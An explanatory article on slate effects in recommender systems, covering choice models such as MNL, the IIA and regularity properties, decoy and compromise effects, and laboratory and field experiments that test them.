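# Slate effects in recommender systems: how items shown together change what people choose

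## What a slate is and what scoring items one by one assumes

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse. The items might be videos, posts, restaurants, flights or products. The system nearly always shows several at once. Researchers call this set a slate, and the user may choose one item from it, several, or none. Someone ordering lunch may choose a noodle bar because they like noodles, or because the other restaurants on the screen were all expensive. The second case is an example of a slate effect, which is a change in how likely a user is to choose an item, caused by the other items on the slate.

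Slate effects make prediction harder, since the same item can do well on one slate and badly on another. They also mean that a system that selects whole slates could steer people towards an item by changing the items shown with it, without changing the item itself, its price or its description.

### From catalogue to slate

Large systems build slates in stages because a detailed model cannot score every item in time. *OneTrans-V2*, by ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team (2026), describes the usual industrial sequence. Retrieval picks thousands of candidates from a catalogue of around a billion items. Pre-ranking cuts these to hundreds, using a score for each candidate that takes little compute. Fine-ranking then orders the remaining candidates using richer information about each item and its match to the user. The whole sequence takes a few hundred milliseconds. *UniRec* (2026) describes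 the general rule that each stage scores every candidate it receives and passes on those with the highest scores.

The scores come from records of past behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a study from Google, describes a typical system. It logs what it showed and how users responded, and engineers train a model on those logs to predict how a given user will respond to a given item. The system then ranks items by predicted response and shows the top few. The responses may be clicks, viewing time, ratings or shares. At the time of the study, YouTube's ranker combined several of these.

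The For You feed of the social network X is one such system, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the part of its code that X released in 2025. The feed gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and a model predicts 15 probabilities for each, such as the chance that the viewer will like, reply to or repost it. A weighted sum of these probabilities is the post's base score, which is then adjusted by multipliers. With the code's default settings, a reply from an account that the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, of its base score. The weights in the released code all default to zero and X sets the real ones elsewhere, so the audit could not determine which of the predicted responses raise a post's score.

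X (2026) explains in the notes to a later version of the code that the new ranking model can use the viewer's history when it scores a post, but not the other candidates. X says this keeps a post's score the same whatever else is in the batch, so the system can store and reuse it. A later step takes some account of the slate's make-up by lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author, but this is a rule for variety and doesn't predict how one post changes the appeal of another. Some other systems add a re-ranking stage. *SurvEval* (2026) divides re-ranking methods into those that produce the final ranking within a single framework, for instance by refining item scores with information about the list, and those that generate several candidate lists and then evaluate each as a whole.

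### Three assumptions about how items compete

An item-level model scores each item for a user independently of the other items on the slate. Its assumptions about choice depend on how we interpret the score.

In the simplest interpretation, an item's score is the probability that a user will click it, and it depends only on that user and that item. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) say in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* that traditional methods for learning from clicks and similar behavior make this assumption, treating each choice as independent of all others. This may be tolerable for a feed in which people like many posts in a row, but it quickly fails when a person orders only one lunch. If four restaurants have order probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 20 percent, the total is an impossible 110 percent.

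The multinomial logit model, or MNL, adds competition in the simplest way. Each item has a fixed utility for the user, plus a random term for everything the analyst cannot observe, and the user picks the item with the highest total. If the random terms are independent draws from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing item i from slate S is

P(i | S) = v(i) / (v(0) + Σ v(j)), with the sum running over every item j in S.

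Here v(i) is the item's weight, the exponential of its utility, and v(0) is the weight of the outside option, choosing nothing from the slate. Only the ratios between weights matter, so analysts can set v(0) to 1. The weights are still set item by item, and Ie and colleagues suggest taking them directly from a system's existing click predictions. Items affect one another only through the shared denominator.

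MNL describes a single choice. Ie and colleagues argue that this suits YouTube, where a user can watch only one video at a time, and they treat a return to the slate for a second video as a new choice.

The most permissive assumption lets an item's weight depend on the whole set, so that v(i) becomes v(i, S). The same restaurant may then look cheap in one slate and expensive in another. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) starts from the extreme case, a "choice system" in which every possible set has its own choice probabilities, with no restriction linking the probabilities of different sets. The paper then proposes a simplified version of that system as its model.

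### A worked example

Suppose a lunch app shows restaurants A, B and C, with MNL weights of 4, 3 and 2, and ordering nothing has a weight of 1. The weights add up to 10, so the shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If the app adds restaurant D, with a weight of 2.5, the total rises to 12.5.

| Option | Weight | Share with three restaurants | Share with four restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40% | 32% |
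| B | 3 | 30% | 24% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 16% |
| D | 2.5 | not shown | 20% |
| Order nothing | 1 | 10% | 8% |

Every existing share falls by a fifth, including the share of people who order nothing. The calculation uses nothing about D except its weight, so A loses the same eight points whether D is a second noodle bar next door to A or a pizzeria across town.

The ratio of A's share to B's is 4 to 3 both before and after, because the denominator cancels when one share is divided by the other. Under this property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the ratio of any two items' choice probabilities is the same on every slate that contains both.

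Adding the new option also didn't raise any existing option's share. This property is called regularity. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026) defines it formally: for any set A, any existing choice a and any new option a′, P(a | A with a′ added) ≤ P(a | A). The existing choice may be the outside option. According to the paper, researchers commonly regard regularity as the weakest form of rational choice, and most standard models satisfy it.

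IIA is a much stricter assumption than regularity, as an example from Krause and Oosterhuis shows. For two items with utilities of 3 and 1, MNL and the exponomial model both predict shares of 88.1 and 11.9 percent. When a third item with a utility of 2 is added, it takes 24.5 percent under either model. Under MNL, the original two shares fall in proportion, to 66.5 and 9.0 percent. Under the exponomial model, they fall to 70.2 and 5.3 percent, which raises the ratio between them from about 7 to about 13. This violates IIA but is consistent with regularity, because neither share rises.

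The exponomial model also gives each item a fixed utility; only the shape of the random term differs. Models of this family always satisfy regularity, because a new item can overtake the user's favourite but cannot change the order of the existing items. They therefore cannot produce the attraction effect, in which an item's share rises after a clearly worse option is added. Krause and Oosterhuis cite empirical studies that find IIA inaccurate in many settings, but a failure of IIA is weaker evidence against fixed utilities, because pooled data can violate IIA even when nobody's judgement of any item changes. If half the users want noodles and half want pizza, a second noodle bar will take its share from the first noodle bar and none from the pizzeria.

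The example also shows a problem with training on logs. If the app replaces A with a restaurant of weight 0.5, B's share on the three-restaurant slate rises from 30 to 46 percent, although nobody's opinion of B has changed. An item-level click model trained on these logs estimates B's average success across the slates the previous system built, so it underrates items that usually appeared beside strong rivals. As Krause and Oosterhuis argue, a model has to account for the alternatives shown to distinguish liking an item from finding it the best option on the slate.

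### Why systems score items one by one all the same

The number of possible slates is the main obstacle to going beyond item-by-item scoring. In a small example from *SlateFree* (Giovanidis, 2022), a catalogue of 100 items allows about 4 million slates of 4, ignoring order. Counting order multiplies that figure by 24. If a real system's early stages leave 500 candidates, there are roughly 2.5 × 10^20 possible slates of ten, whereas scoring the candidates separately takes 500 calculations and a sort. According to Ie and colleagues, a production system often has tens of milliseconds to find the best slate.

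Learning about each slate separately takes too much data as well as too much time. An unrestricted choice system for those 100 items needs a probability for each item on each slate, or nearly 16 million numbers for a single user, while MNL needs 100 weights. Every appearance of an item on any slate adds evidence about its weight, which also applies to slates the system has never shown. Ie and colleagues found this advantage in a simulation with 1,140 possible slates. A learner that treated each slate as a separate action improved on random recommendations by 2.2 percent. SlateQ, their method for learning long-term values item by item, improved on them by 6.3 percent and took about a sixth of the training time.

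Scoring items separately still finds the best slate if MNL is correct and the only aim is that the user picks something. The chance of a pick then depends only on the sum of the items' weights, so the best slate of a given size consists of the items with the highest weights. This no longer holds when picks differ in value. Suppose a slate has one item of weight 1 that is worth 10 to the platform if chosen, and the outside option also has weight 1. The expected value is 5. Adding a popular item of weight 3 that is worth only 1 lowers the expected value to 2.6, because most choices now go to the added item. The other items on a slate therefore affect a platform's objective even under MNL, where they cannot change how appealing one item is relative to another.

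### Position is a separate matter

Items near the top of a list tend to get more attention. A position effect is a change in an item's chance of being chosen caused by its place in the list, while a slate effect is a change caused by the other items shown with it. The two are easy to confuse in data because adding an item to a list often moves the others.

*Optimizing Expected Utility in a Multinomial Logit Model with Position Bias* (2014) contains an example that violates regularity, because adding a product makes customers more likely to buy nothing. The model multiplies each product's MNL weight by the visibility of its slot, which is 2 for the top slot and 1 for the next. At first the shop shows only a product of weight 3, in the top slot. Its effective weight is 6, and one customer in seven buys nothing. The shop then adds a product of weight 1 that earns more per sale, and revenue is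 highest with the new product on top. The effective weights are now 2 for the new product and 3 for the old one, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 14.3 to 16.7 percent. The rise comes from moving the stronger product down. If it had kept the top slot, with the new product below, the share would have fallen to 12.5 percent. To isolate a slate effect, one has to compare slates on which the item under study keeps its slot.

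Fixed visibilities are only one way to model position. In the cascade model, which Ie and colleagues describe as popular for explaining how people browse ordered lists, the user reads from the top and stops at the first item that appeals. Suppose 30 percent of the people who reach the item in the second slot would choose it. If 40 percent of users choose the item above and stop there, 18 percent of all users choose the second item. If only 10 percent stop at the item above, 27 percent choose the second. This is a slate effect because the difference comes from the item above, although it works entirely through attention and doesn't change the user's opinion of the second item.

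## How items on a slate affect one another

The other items on a slate can change how appealing an item looks, as well as how much attention it gets. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with very small slates. Typically, one group of people chooses between two products, and another group chooses among the same two and a third. Much of this work concerns the attraction, similarity and compromise effects, each of which produces a different pattern in the share of people who choose each product.

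### The patterns in a table of shares

Suppose a shop sells two models of headphones, A and B. A costs $40 and has a sound rating of 60 out of 100, while B costs $60 and has a rating of 80. Half of the customers buy A and half buy B.

The shop now adds D, which costs $48 and has a rating of 55. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A dominates D because it is cheaper and has a higher rating. B doesn't dominate D because B is more expensive. D can serve as a decoy, with A as the target and B as the competitor. If 4 percent of customers buy D, MNL predicts shares of 48 percent for A, 48 percent for B and 4 percent for D, since A and B must lose share in proportion. An attraction effect might instead give 56, 41 and 3 percent. The ratio of A's share to B's would then rise from 1 to about 1.4, which breaks IIA. A's share would also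 rise from 50 to 56 percent, which breaks regularity.

In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. In the usual example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the bus company adds a blue bus with the same route, fare and timetable. If the blue bus has the same weight as the red one, MNL predicts a third for each option, which means a sixth of all commuters would stop driving because a bus in another colour was available. A more plausible result is 50 percent for the car and 25 percent for each bus. The headphone shop would see the same pattern if it added A in a second colour and the shares became 25 percent for each colour of A and 50 percent for B. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, attribute the bus example to McFadden (1974) and class it as a theoretical counterexample,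 meaning a set of choice probabilities claimed to be plausible rather than observed in an experiment.

In an example of the compromise effect, the shop adds C, which costs $80 and has a rating of 95. C doesn't dominate A or B and isn't dominated by either, but it puts B in the middle on both price and quality. If C takes 25 percent of sales, MNL predicts 37.5 percent each for A and B. A compromise effect might instead give A 30 percent, B 45 percent and C 25 percent. B loses fewer sales than A, so its share of the sales that go to A or B rises from 50 to 60 percent.

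Davis-Stober and colleagues call a rise in relative share, like B's here, a weak effect, and a rise in absolute share a strong one. For a strong compromise effect, B would need more than 50 percent of all sales. The attraction effect is nearly always strong when it occurs, because the decoy takes so few sales. With D at 4 percent, MNL predicts a 48 percent share for A, so A needs to beat that prediction by only a little over two points to exceed its original 50 percent.

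The effects can conflict. D resembles A more than B, so the similarity effect predicts that A loses the most share when D is added, whereas the attraction effect predicts that A gains share. C is closer to B than to A, so the similarity effect predicts that B loses more share when C is added, whereas the compromise effect predicts that A does. For this reason, Davis-Stober and colleagues separate the claim that an effect will occur from the weaker claim that it can. An effect's name describes how the shares changed in one set, and a designer can't use it to predict what adding another item will do.

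### What mixed tastes can explain

A mixture of people with fixed tastes can look like a compromise effect, just as a mixture of noodle lovers and pizza lovers can break IIA. Suppose four shoppers have fixed rankings of the three pairs of headphones, from best to worst: A-C-B, B-A-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Any two options split these shoppers evenly. When the shop offers all three, A gets one shopper, B gets two and C gets one. B's share relative to A rises from a half to two thirds. This is a weak compromise effect, even though all four shoppers picked their favourite. The example adapts one of several that Davis-Stober and colleagues construct to show that fixed preferences can produce weak similarity and compromise effects.

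Two of these shoppers are odd because they rank the middle option last. In 1993, Tversky and Simonson proposed a condition that rules out such populations: people whose favourite is C must be at least as likely to prefer B to A as everyone else is. The example fails this condition because the one shopper who likes C best prefers A to B, while two of the other three prefer B. When the condition holds and preferences are fixed, adding C cannot raise B's share relative to A. A weak compromise effect is therefore evidence of a real context effect only to the extent that the condition is believable for the products in question. It is easy to believe for cameras that differ in price and quality. It would be harder to believe for holidays, where someone might like either a cheap week camping or a luxury hotel and dislike anything in between.

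Pooling different people's choices can also hide an effect or create one. Davis-Stober and colleagues give an example of two people who each show a weak similarity effect but whose average shows none, and another of two people who show no similarity effect but whose average shows one.

Regularity is a more informative test because differences in people's tastes cannot cause violations of it. In a random utility model, the general family that includes MNL, each person's ranking of the options at the moment of choice doesn't depend on the slate. Everyone who picks A from A, B and D would therefore also pick it from A and B, so adding D cannot raise A's share, whatever the mix of tastes. If A's share does rise from 50 to 56 percent, at least six people in every hundred would pick B from the pair but A from the three.

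This argument holds only if the two groups have the same mix of tastes, which random assignment provides apart from chance differences. Passing the regularity test also does not rule out context effects, because a new option that sells well takes share from all the other items and may hide a gain by one of them.

| Pattern, starting from A and B at 50% each | Example shares | Fits IIA? | Fits regularity? |
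|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional loss (MNL) | A 48, B 48, D 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity effect | A 25, copy of A 25, B 50 | No | Yes |
| Compromise effect, relative share only | A 30, B 45, C 25 | No | Yes |
| Compromise effect, absolute share | A 22, B 57, C 21 | No | No |
| Attraction effect | A 56, B 41, D 3 | No | No |

The table assumes that the analyst has seen both the pair and the set of three. Many interfaces always show the same number of items, so an experimenter can only swap one companion of A and B for another. Differences in people's tastes can explain some of the effects of these swaps. Suppose 5 percent of people like a companion A′ best and B second, another 5 percent like a companion B′ best and A second, and the rest are split evenly between A and B. When the slate shows A, B and A′, 50 percent choose A and 45 percent choose B. When B′ replaces A′, 45 percent choose A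 and 50 percent choose B, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Regularity still limits how large such a swing can be. A's share with A′ present cannot exceed its share in the pair. When B′ is added instead, B's share cannot rise, so A can lose at most the share that B′ takes. A's share with A′ can therefore exceed its share with B′ by at most the share of B′. In this example both the swing and the share of B′ are 5 points, so the swap is just consistent with fixed preferences, but a swing of 20 points with the same B′ share would not be.

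### Two kinds of complementarity

The word "complement" is used for two different ways that other items on a slate can help an item. In the first, one item's presence makes another more appealing. A viewer who sees that a series has a second season may be more willing to start the first, even though they will watch only one thing tonight. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) represents this with a score for each ordered pair of items, which measures how favourable one item's presence is for the other. A decoy is also a complement in this sense, because it raises demand for the target. The score alone doesn't show whether the other item gave the user a good reason for their choice.

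The second kind concerns items that people consume together, such as pasta and sauce. Suppose that of 100 shoppers who see both, 40 buy both, 10 buy only pasta, 10 buy only sauce and 40 buy neither. Pfannschmidt and colleagues point out that a single-choice function always returns exactly one object. A model of this kind must assign each shopper to pasta, sauce or nothing, so it cannot represent the 40 who buy both.

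An analyst might get around this by counting every purchase as a separate choice, giving 50 choices of pasta, 50 of sauce and 40 of nothing. An MNL model fitted to these records gives pasta a 36 percent share and predicts a rise to 56 percent if the shop runs out of sauce. But if the 40 shoppers who bought both wanted pasta only with sauce, pasta sales would fall from 50 to 10. The model predicts a rise instead of a fall because it can treat two items only as substitutes.

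The problem doesn't show up in item totals. If 25 shoppers had bought both, 25 only pasta, 25 only sauce and 25 neither, each product would still have sold 50 units, even though buying one would have been unrelated to buying the other. The number of joint purchases is also weak evidence by itself. People who cook at home may buy more of everything, so pasta and sauce would often be bought together even if neither made the other more useful. This is another effect of mixed tastes, and the remedy is similar. Researchers can remove one product or change its price for a random group of shoppers, then measure how sales of the other change.

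A model of joint consumption can treat every possible basket as a separate option, but ten items already make 1,024 baskets, including the empty one. Pfannschmidt and colleagues' model instead returns every item whose score passes a threshold, so the chosen set can be any size.

### The founding experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) introduced the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. In one version of the beer problem, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A typical decoy also cost $1.80 but was rated 40.

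Huber and colleagues compared groups that saw different sets and found that a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share, for instance, rose from 44 percent without a decoy to 66 percent with one. Only about 2 percent of choices went to the decoy, so a loss for one of the original options was mostly a gain for the other, and chance alone would nearly always leave one of them above its starting share. The evidence for an attraction effect is that the gains went mostly to the target, whose share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons.

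The effect was weaker when the same people chose twice. Ninety-three of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, and the target's share of all their choices was 53 percent without a decoy and 56 percent with one. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier answers. Earlier studies had found no violations of regularity, which Huber and colleagues explain by saying that the options added in those studies were chosen often enough to hide any gain for an existing option.

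Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, ran a larger test with 372 students. The two main options were a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer with a rating of 75, and Simonson varied which of them the decoy was placed near.

| Beers on offer | $1.90 beer | $2.80 beer | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two beers alone | 31% | 69% | none |
| Plus a $2.20 beer rated 65, worse than the $1.90 beer | 43% | 55% | 2% |
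| Plus a $3.10 beer rated 75, worse than the $2.80 beer | 19% | 77% | 4% |

Changing only the decoy moved the $1.90 beer's share by 24 points. The decoy that lowered its share had a 4 percent share itself, so by the limit described above, the swing could be at most 4 points if preferences were fixed. In the same study, the share of the car with the better ride changed even more, from 23 to 62 percent.

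Simonson also predicted the compromise effect and found it in apartments, calculators, calculator batteries, mouthwash and televisions. An option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle of the set than when it wasn't, and nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant. The battery test is the cleanest because the third battery was shown but unavailable, so it could not take share from the other two. One of those two lasted 12 hours with a 2 percent risk of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4 percent risk. The 12-hour battery's share was 57 percent when the two appeared alone. It rose to 66 percent when students also saw an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, which put the 12-hour battery in the middle. It fell to 40 percent when the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours with a 6 percent risk, which put the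 14-hour battery in the middle.

Simonson and Tversky used more realistic materials in *Choice in Context* (1992), including pictures and descriptions from a shop catalogue. They ran 22 experiments with 100 to 220 participants each. In the best known, 106 people chose between two Minolta cameras at $169.99 and $239.99, and split evenly. Another 115 people could also choose a $469.99 model, and the shares, from cheapest to most expensive, were 22, 57 and 21 percent. Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the $239.99 model rose from 50 to 72 percent, far more than chance would explain, which is strong evidence against IIA. That model's share of all choices rose only from 50 to 57 percent, which is within the range of chance for groups of this size, so the result alone is not strong evidence against regularity.

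Simonson and Tversky ran several other tests with inferior options. In one, people could take $6 or trade it for an elegant Cross pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When the choice also included an unattractive pen, 46 percent took the Cross and 2 percent took the other pen. The increase for the Cross was only marginally significant. Some participants received what they chose. In another test, people handled samples of paper towels and facial tissues before choosing. A good paper towel was chosen by 63 percent when the slate also included a poor paper towel, and by 52 percent when it included a poor tissue instead. That 11-point difference is larger than the 7 percent who chose the poor tissue, but the gap between the two figures could be due to chance.

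Adding a middle option can take much more share from the cheapest option than from the most expensive one. When people chose between a $39.99 Emerson cassette player and a top Sony model at $149.99, 51 percent chose the Emerson and 49 percent the Sony. When a $64.99 Sony was added, 9 percent chose the Emerson, 48 percent the middle model and 43 percent the top one. The Emerson lost 42 percentage points, while the top Sony lost 6. Simonson and Tversky call this polarization and found it in several products that differed in price and quality. They suspect that people dislike having the lowest quality in a set more than paying the highest price.

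All of these slates were tiny, and most of the options had two clearly stated attributes, so anyone could easily spot a dominated option. Huber and colleagues expected that more options or more attributes would weaken the effect of dominance by making it harder to see. Later laboratory studies have sometimes failed to find the effect or even found its reverse. According to Davis-Stober and colleagues' summary of this work, context effects are more reliable when attributes are concrete and easy to compare, such as amounts of money, and when people have time to deliberate. The layout of the options also matters. The next section covers field tests, which are an even harder test of these effects.

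### Why a decoy might help its target

Some explanations concern how people perceive and weigh attributes. In the beer example, the competitor's quality rating is 20 points higher than the target's. A decoy with a rating of 40 widens the range of ratings from 20 points to 30, which may make the competitor's lead look smaller. If so, a decoy with a rating of 30 should help the target even more. Huber and colleagues found a gain of about 13 points with each decoy, so a simple effect of range cannot be the whole explanation. To make the target's price advantage seem larger, they also tried decoys that added another price between the two, such as $2.20 between $1.80 and $2.60. The gain was only 4 points and not statistically significant.

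Simonson and Tversky proposed a different version, in which people judge the exchange rate between attributes by comparing it with others they have seen. They predicted that rates seen in one choice would also affect the next. Participants first chose among computers for which extra memory cost either $4 or 50 cents per kilobyte, and then among computers for which it cost $2. In the second round, 52 percent of those who had seen the expensive memory chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the cheap memory. Options seen earlier can therefore affect a choice much as options shown together do. The result is also evidence against the idea that a decoy simply draws people to its part of the range, because participants tended to prefer the later option furthest from what they had just seen.

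Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option they can most easily justify. "It is cheaper and better than that one" justifies a choice to anyone, whatever their tastes. If this explanation is right, the attraction effect should be stronger among people who expect to defend their choices, so Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their decisions and promised others confidentiality. In his statistical model, dominating a decoy multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 in the confidential group and 5 in the group expecting evaluation. The effect doesn't require an audience, since it appeared in the confidential group, though people may still want reasons for themselves. The evidence was weaker for the compromise effect, which was stronger under evaluation in a pilot study but not significantly so in the main study.

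Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, also give dominance a central role, but as a way to simplify the task. In their account, people look for an option that clearly beats another and choose it, so a decoy should make choosing easier. Simonson's recordings of 21 students thinking aloud suggest the opposite. When students chose the dominating option without first declaring one attribute more important, they tended to talk for longer and were more likely to call the decision difficult. But the recordings don't establish whether a decoy makes choosing easier or harder, since people may rely on dominance precisely when a choice is already hard.

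A third explanation treats the effect as a reasonable inference from what is on offer. In its simplest form, shoppers assume that everything on the shelf is there because people buy it. A second product resembling A then suggests that A's type is popular, which makes A more appealing to shoppers who want what others want. Huber and colleagues raised this possibility, and *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect* (Mishra, Umesh and Stem, 1993) tested it with beer, cars and television sets and reported that it held. The perceived popularity of the decoy was one of seven variables that together explained much of the change in the effect. The others included how well people knew the type of product and how similar the decoy seemed to the target.

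A more general version of this explanation doesn't depend on beliefs about other shoppers. Suppose a shopper can't tell how good A, B and D are, and regards every order of the three as equally likely. A and B are then equally good bets. If the shopper notices that A is better than D, while B remains hard to compare with either, three orders are left: A-B-D, A-D-B and B-A-D. A ranks above B in two of them, so the chance that A is better than B rises from a half to two thirds, and it makes sense to switch to A. This violates regularity without any mistake in reasoning, because the decoy, D, has changed what the shopper believes. So although a violation of regularity rules out fixed utilities, it doesn't show that the person chose badly.

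If inference causes the effect, the effect should shrink when people know the options well and disappear when they learn nothing new from the set. Simonson and Tversky tested the second prediction by first having two groups study the same five microwave ovens. One group then chose between an Emerson and a Panasonic, both at 35 percent off, and 43 percent took the Panasonic. The other group could also choose a larger Panasonic at 10 percent off, and the share of the first Panasonic rose to 60 percent. Both groups already knew the larger model existed, so they learned nothing new about the market from the choice set. This counts against the idea that people learn from which products are on offer. It is weaker evidence against the version based on comparisons, because people can study five ovens without working out which they prefer, and a third oven in the final choice may prompt a comparison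 they hadn't made.

In the example, the shopper learned something from the comparison only because D might have turned out better than A. If the shop picked D because it was worse than A, a shopper who knew this would already know the result of the comparison and would have no reason to change their estimate from 50 percent.

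## How large the effects are outside the laboratory

Most people in the early experiments chose between products described by a price and a quality rating. Someone buying a television in a shop looks at the picture on the screen instead, and can leave without buying anything. A website falls in between, because it shows prices and star ratings but also photographs, brand names and dozens of alternatives. Since 2014, researchers have disagreed about whether decoys still work in such settings, and few have tested them on real customers.

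### The dispute over replication

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reported 38 studies, most of which found no attraction effect. In 19, people could see, taste or recognize at least one attribute without reading a number, such as when they chose among flavours of Kool-Aid or jelly beans, or among hotel rooms shown in photographs. Each of these studies had between 68 and 681 participants and compared people who saw two options with people who also saw a decoy. None showed a significant rise in the target's share. In one, adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" significantly cut the share of Volvic spring water, from 70 to 52 percent. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect.

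A typical study in this group had about 250 participants, which gives a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points on the change in the target's share. A single study of that size could easily miss the average gain of 9.2 points that Huber and colleagues found in 1982. But the 19 studies together cover more than 4,600 choices, and the target's share fell by 5.9 points on average.

Some of that fall is ordinary competition. The decoys took up to 13 percent of choices, and MNL would predict an average loss of 3.3 points for the target. In the hotel study, the target's share fell from 70 to 67 percent while 13 percent of people chose the decoy, so its share among people who chose one of the original two rooms rose from 70 to 77 percent. But with 129 participants, that rise could easily be due to chance.

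The most informative studies changed only how they presented one attribute. In two, people chose between gambles and saw the chance of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. In another, people chose between televisions and judged picture quality from either a rating or a sample image.

| Choice | Participants | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
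|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, larger prizes | 507 | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| | | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, smaller prizes | 791 | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| | | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| | | Image | 53% | 35% |

The three gains with numbers are statistically significant, but none of the changes with pictures are. For the gambles, though, showing the wheel without a decoy raised the target's share nearly as much as adding the decoy did with numbers, and the target's share with the decoy was almost the same in both formats. Part of the difference between formats therefore comes from the target's higher starting share with the wheel.

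A larger version of the television study, with 4,033 people browsing the web, is harder to interpret because the effect depends on an assumption about random clicking. With ratings, the target's share barely changed, from 29 to 28 percent, and 16 percent of people chose the decoy. Frederick and colleagues assumed that these people had clicked at random and that the same number had clicked each of the other options at random. After they removed those answers, the target's share rose from 10 to 23 percent with ratings and fell from 8 to 7 percent with images.

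Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five tests that gave only numbers, two of the five that added a picture or a verbal description, and none of the 27 in which people could experience an attribute directly. They also repeated the five earlier studies that they knew of that had found the effect with less abstract options, including two by Simonson and Tversky, and could not reproduce any of the results.

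Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, had even less success, producing a reliable effect in 11 of 91 attempts across 23 types of product. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, divide these attempts by format. The effect appeared in 24 percent of the 37 scenarios that used only numbers and in 4 percent of the 54 that used words or images. The 4 percent rate is close to what chance would produce if there were no effect. Using only numbers seems to help, but is far from sufficient to produce the effect.

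Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect*, arguing that a decoy will do little if people already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor, have trouble seeing that the target dominates the decoy, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. The last condition plausibly applies to a water with a revolting name. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) consider the first condition a clear limitation of the earlier research, which had studied only people who were nearly indifferent between the options. Simonson also defended the effect, with some caveats, in an interview with Lee (2014) for Stanford's business school.

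This reply supports the effect's existence better than its usefulness. If a decoy works only on people who are nearly indifferent between the other options and notice that one of them dominates the decoy, a platform needs to know how many of its users meet both conditions.

Later laboratory work has not settled where the limits are. *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (Trendl, Stewart and Mullett, 2020) reported another null result. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023) distinguishes visual attributes that have a scale from those that don't. Volume has a scale, because people can see that one bottle holds more than another, but colour does not. If the effect depends on seeing that one option has more of something, it should survive in pictures that show attributes with a scale. The results with probability wheels are hard to explain this way, because the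 shaded area has a visible size, which people in a follow-up study estimated accurately, yet the decoys had no effect.

### A field experiment with flights

Huber, Payne and Puto conceded that computerized experiments may not explain purchases in physical shops, but thought this criticism applied less to online marketplaces, which often show a product's quality as a number. Flights seem ideal for testing this, since price and duration are both numbers and nearly everyone wants less of each. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on a working flight comparison site and reported it in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*.

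They knew of only one earlier study that had tried decoys on real customers. In 1999, Doyle and colleagues added inferior baked beans to a local grocery store's shelves, such as low-quality beans in damaged cans, and concluded from the purchases that the effect was sizeable. Another paper reported three field experiments on hand hygiene in a food factory, but *Psychological Science* retracted it in 2019 because of anomalies and data collection that could not be traced.

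The flight site lists every itinerary for a route and date and highlights the cheapest and the fastest in a panel at the top. In the decoy version, the panel also held a third itinerary, labelled "Featured". Suppose the cheapest flight costs $540 and takes 24 hours, and the fastest costs $940 and takes 14 hours. These figures are close to the averages in the experiment. A $1,000 flight that takes 16 hours is a decoy for the fastest, because it costs more and takes longer than the fastest but is quicker than the cheapest. A $600 flight that takes 26 hours is a decoy for the cheapest. When both kinds of decoy were available, the site picked one at random.

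The main analysis covers 146,851 searches by 44,255 users, identified by their browsers, over about four and a half months of 2019. Rafai and colleagues found that 17.26 percent of users selected at least one itinerary in one version and 16.92 percent did in the other. The article's text and table are inconsistent about which version had the decoys, but the difference is small enough to be chance either way (p = 0.33). The published test statistic implies a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the decoys changed the overall rate by about one point at most. The share of users who selected the cheapest or fastest itinerary from the panel was also nearly the same, at 5.15 and 5.04 percent.

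These two measures show whether decoys make people more likely to choose something. The test closest to the attraction effect compares the target with the competitor, using the searches in which the site picked the decoy's target at random. In those searches, 2.08 percent of users selected one and 2.03 percent selected the other (p = 0.79), but the text and the table are again inconsistent about which was which.

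So few users selected either flight that this comparison is less precise than you would expect from the number of searches. Without an attraction effect, the target should get half of the selections between it and the competitor. The published figures put its true share between about 45 and 55 percent. A nine-point gain like the one in 1982 would have raised it to 59 percent, so the experiment is good evidence against an effect that large, but it can't rule out a gain of one or two points.

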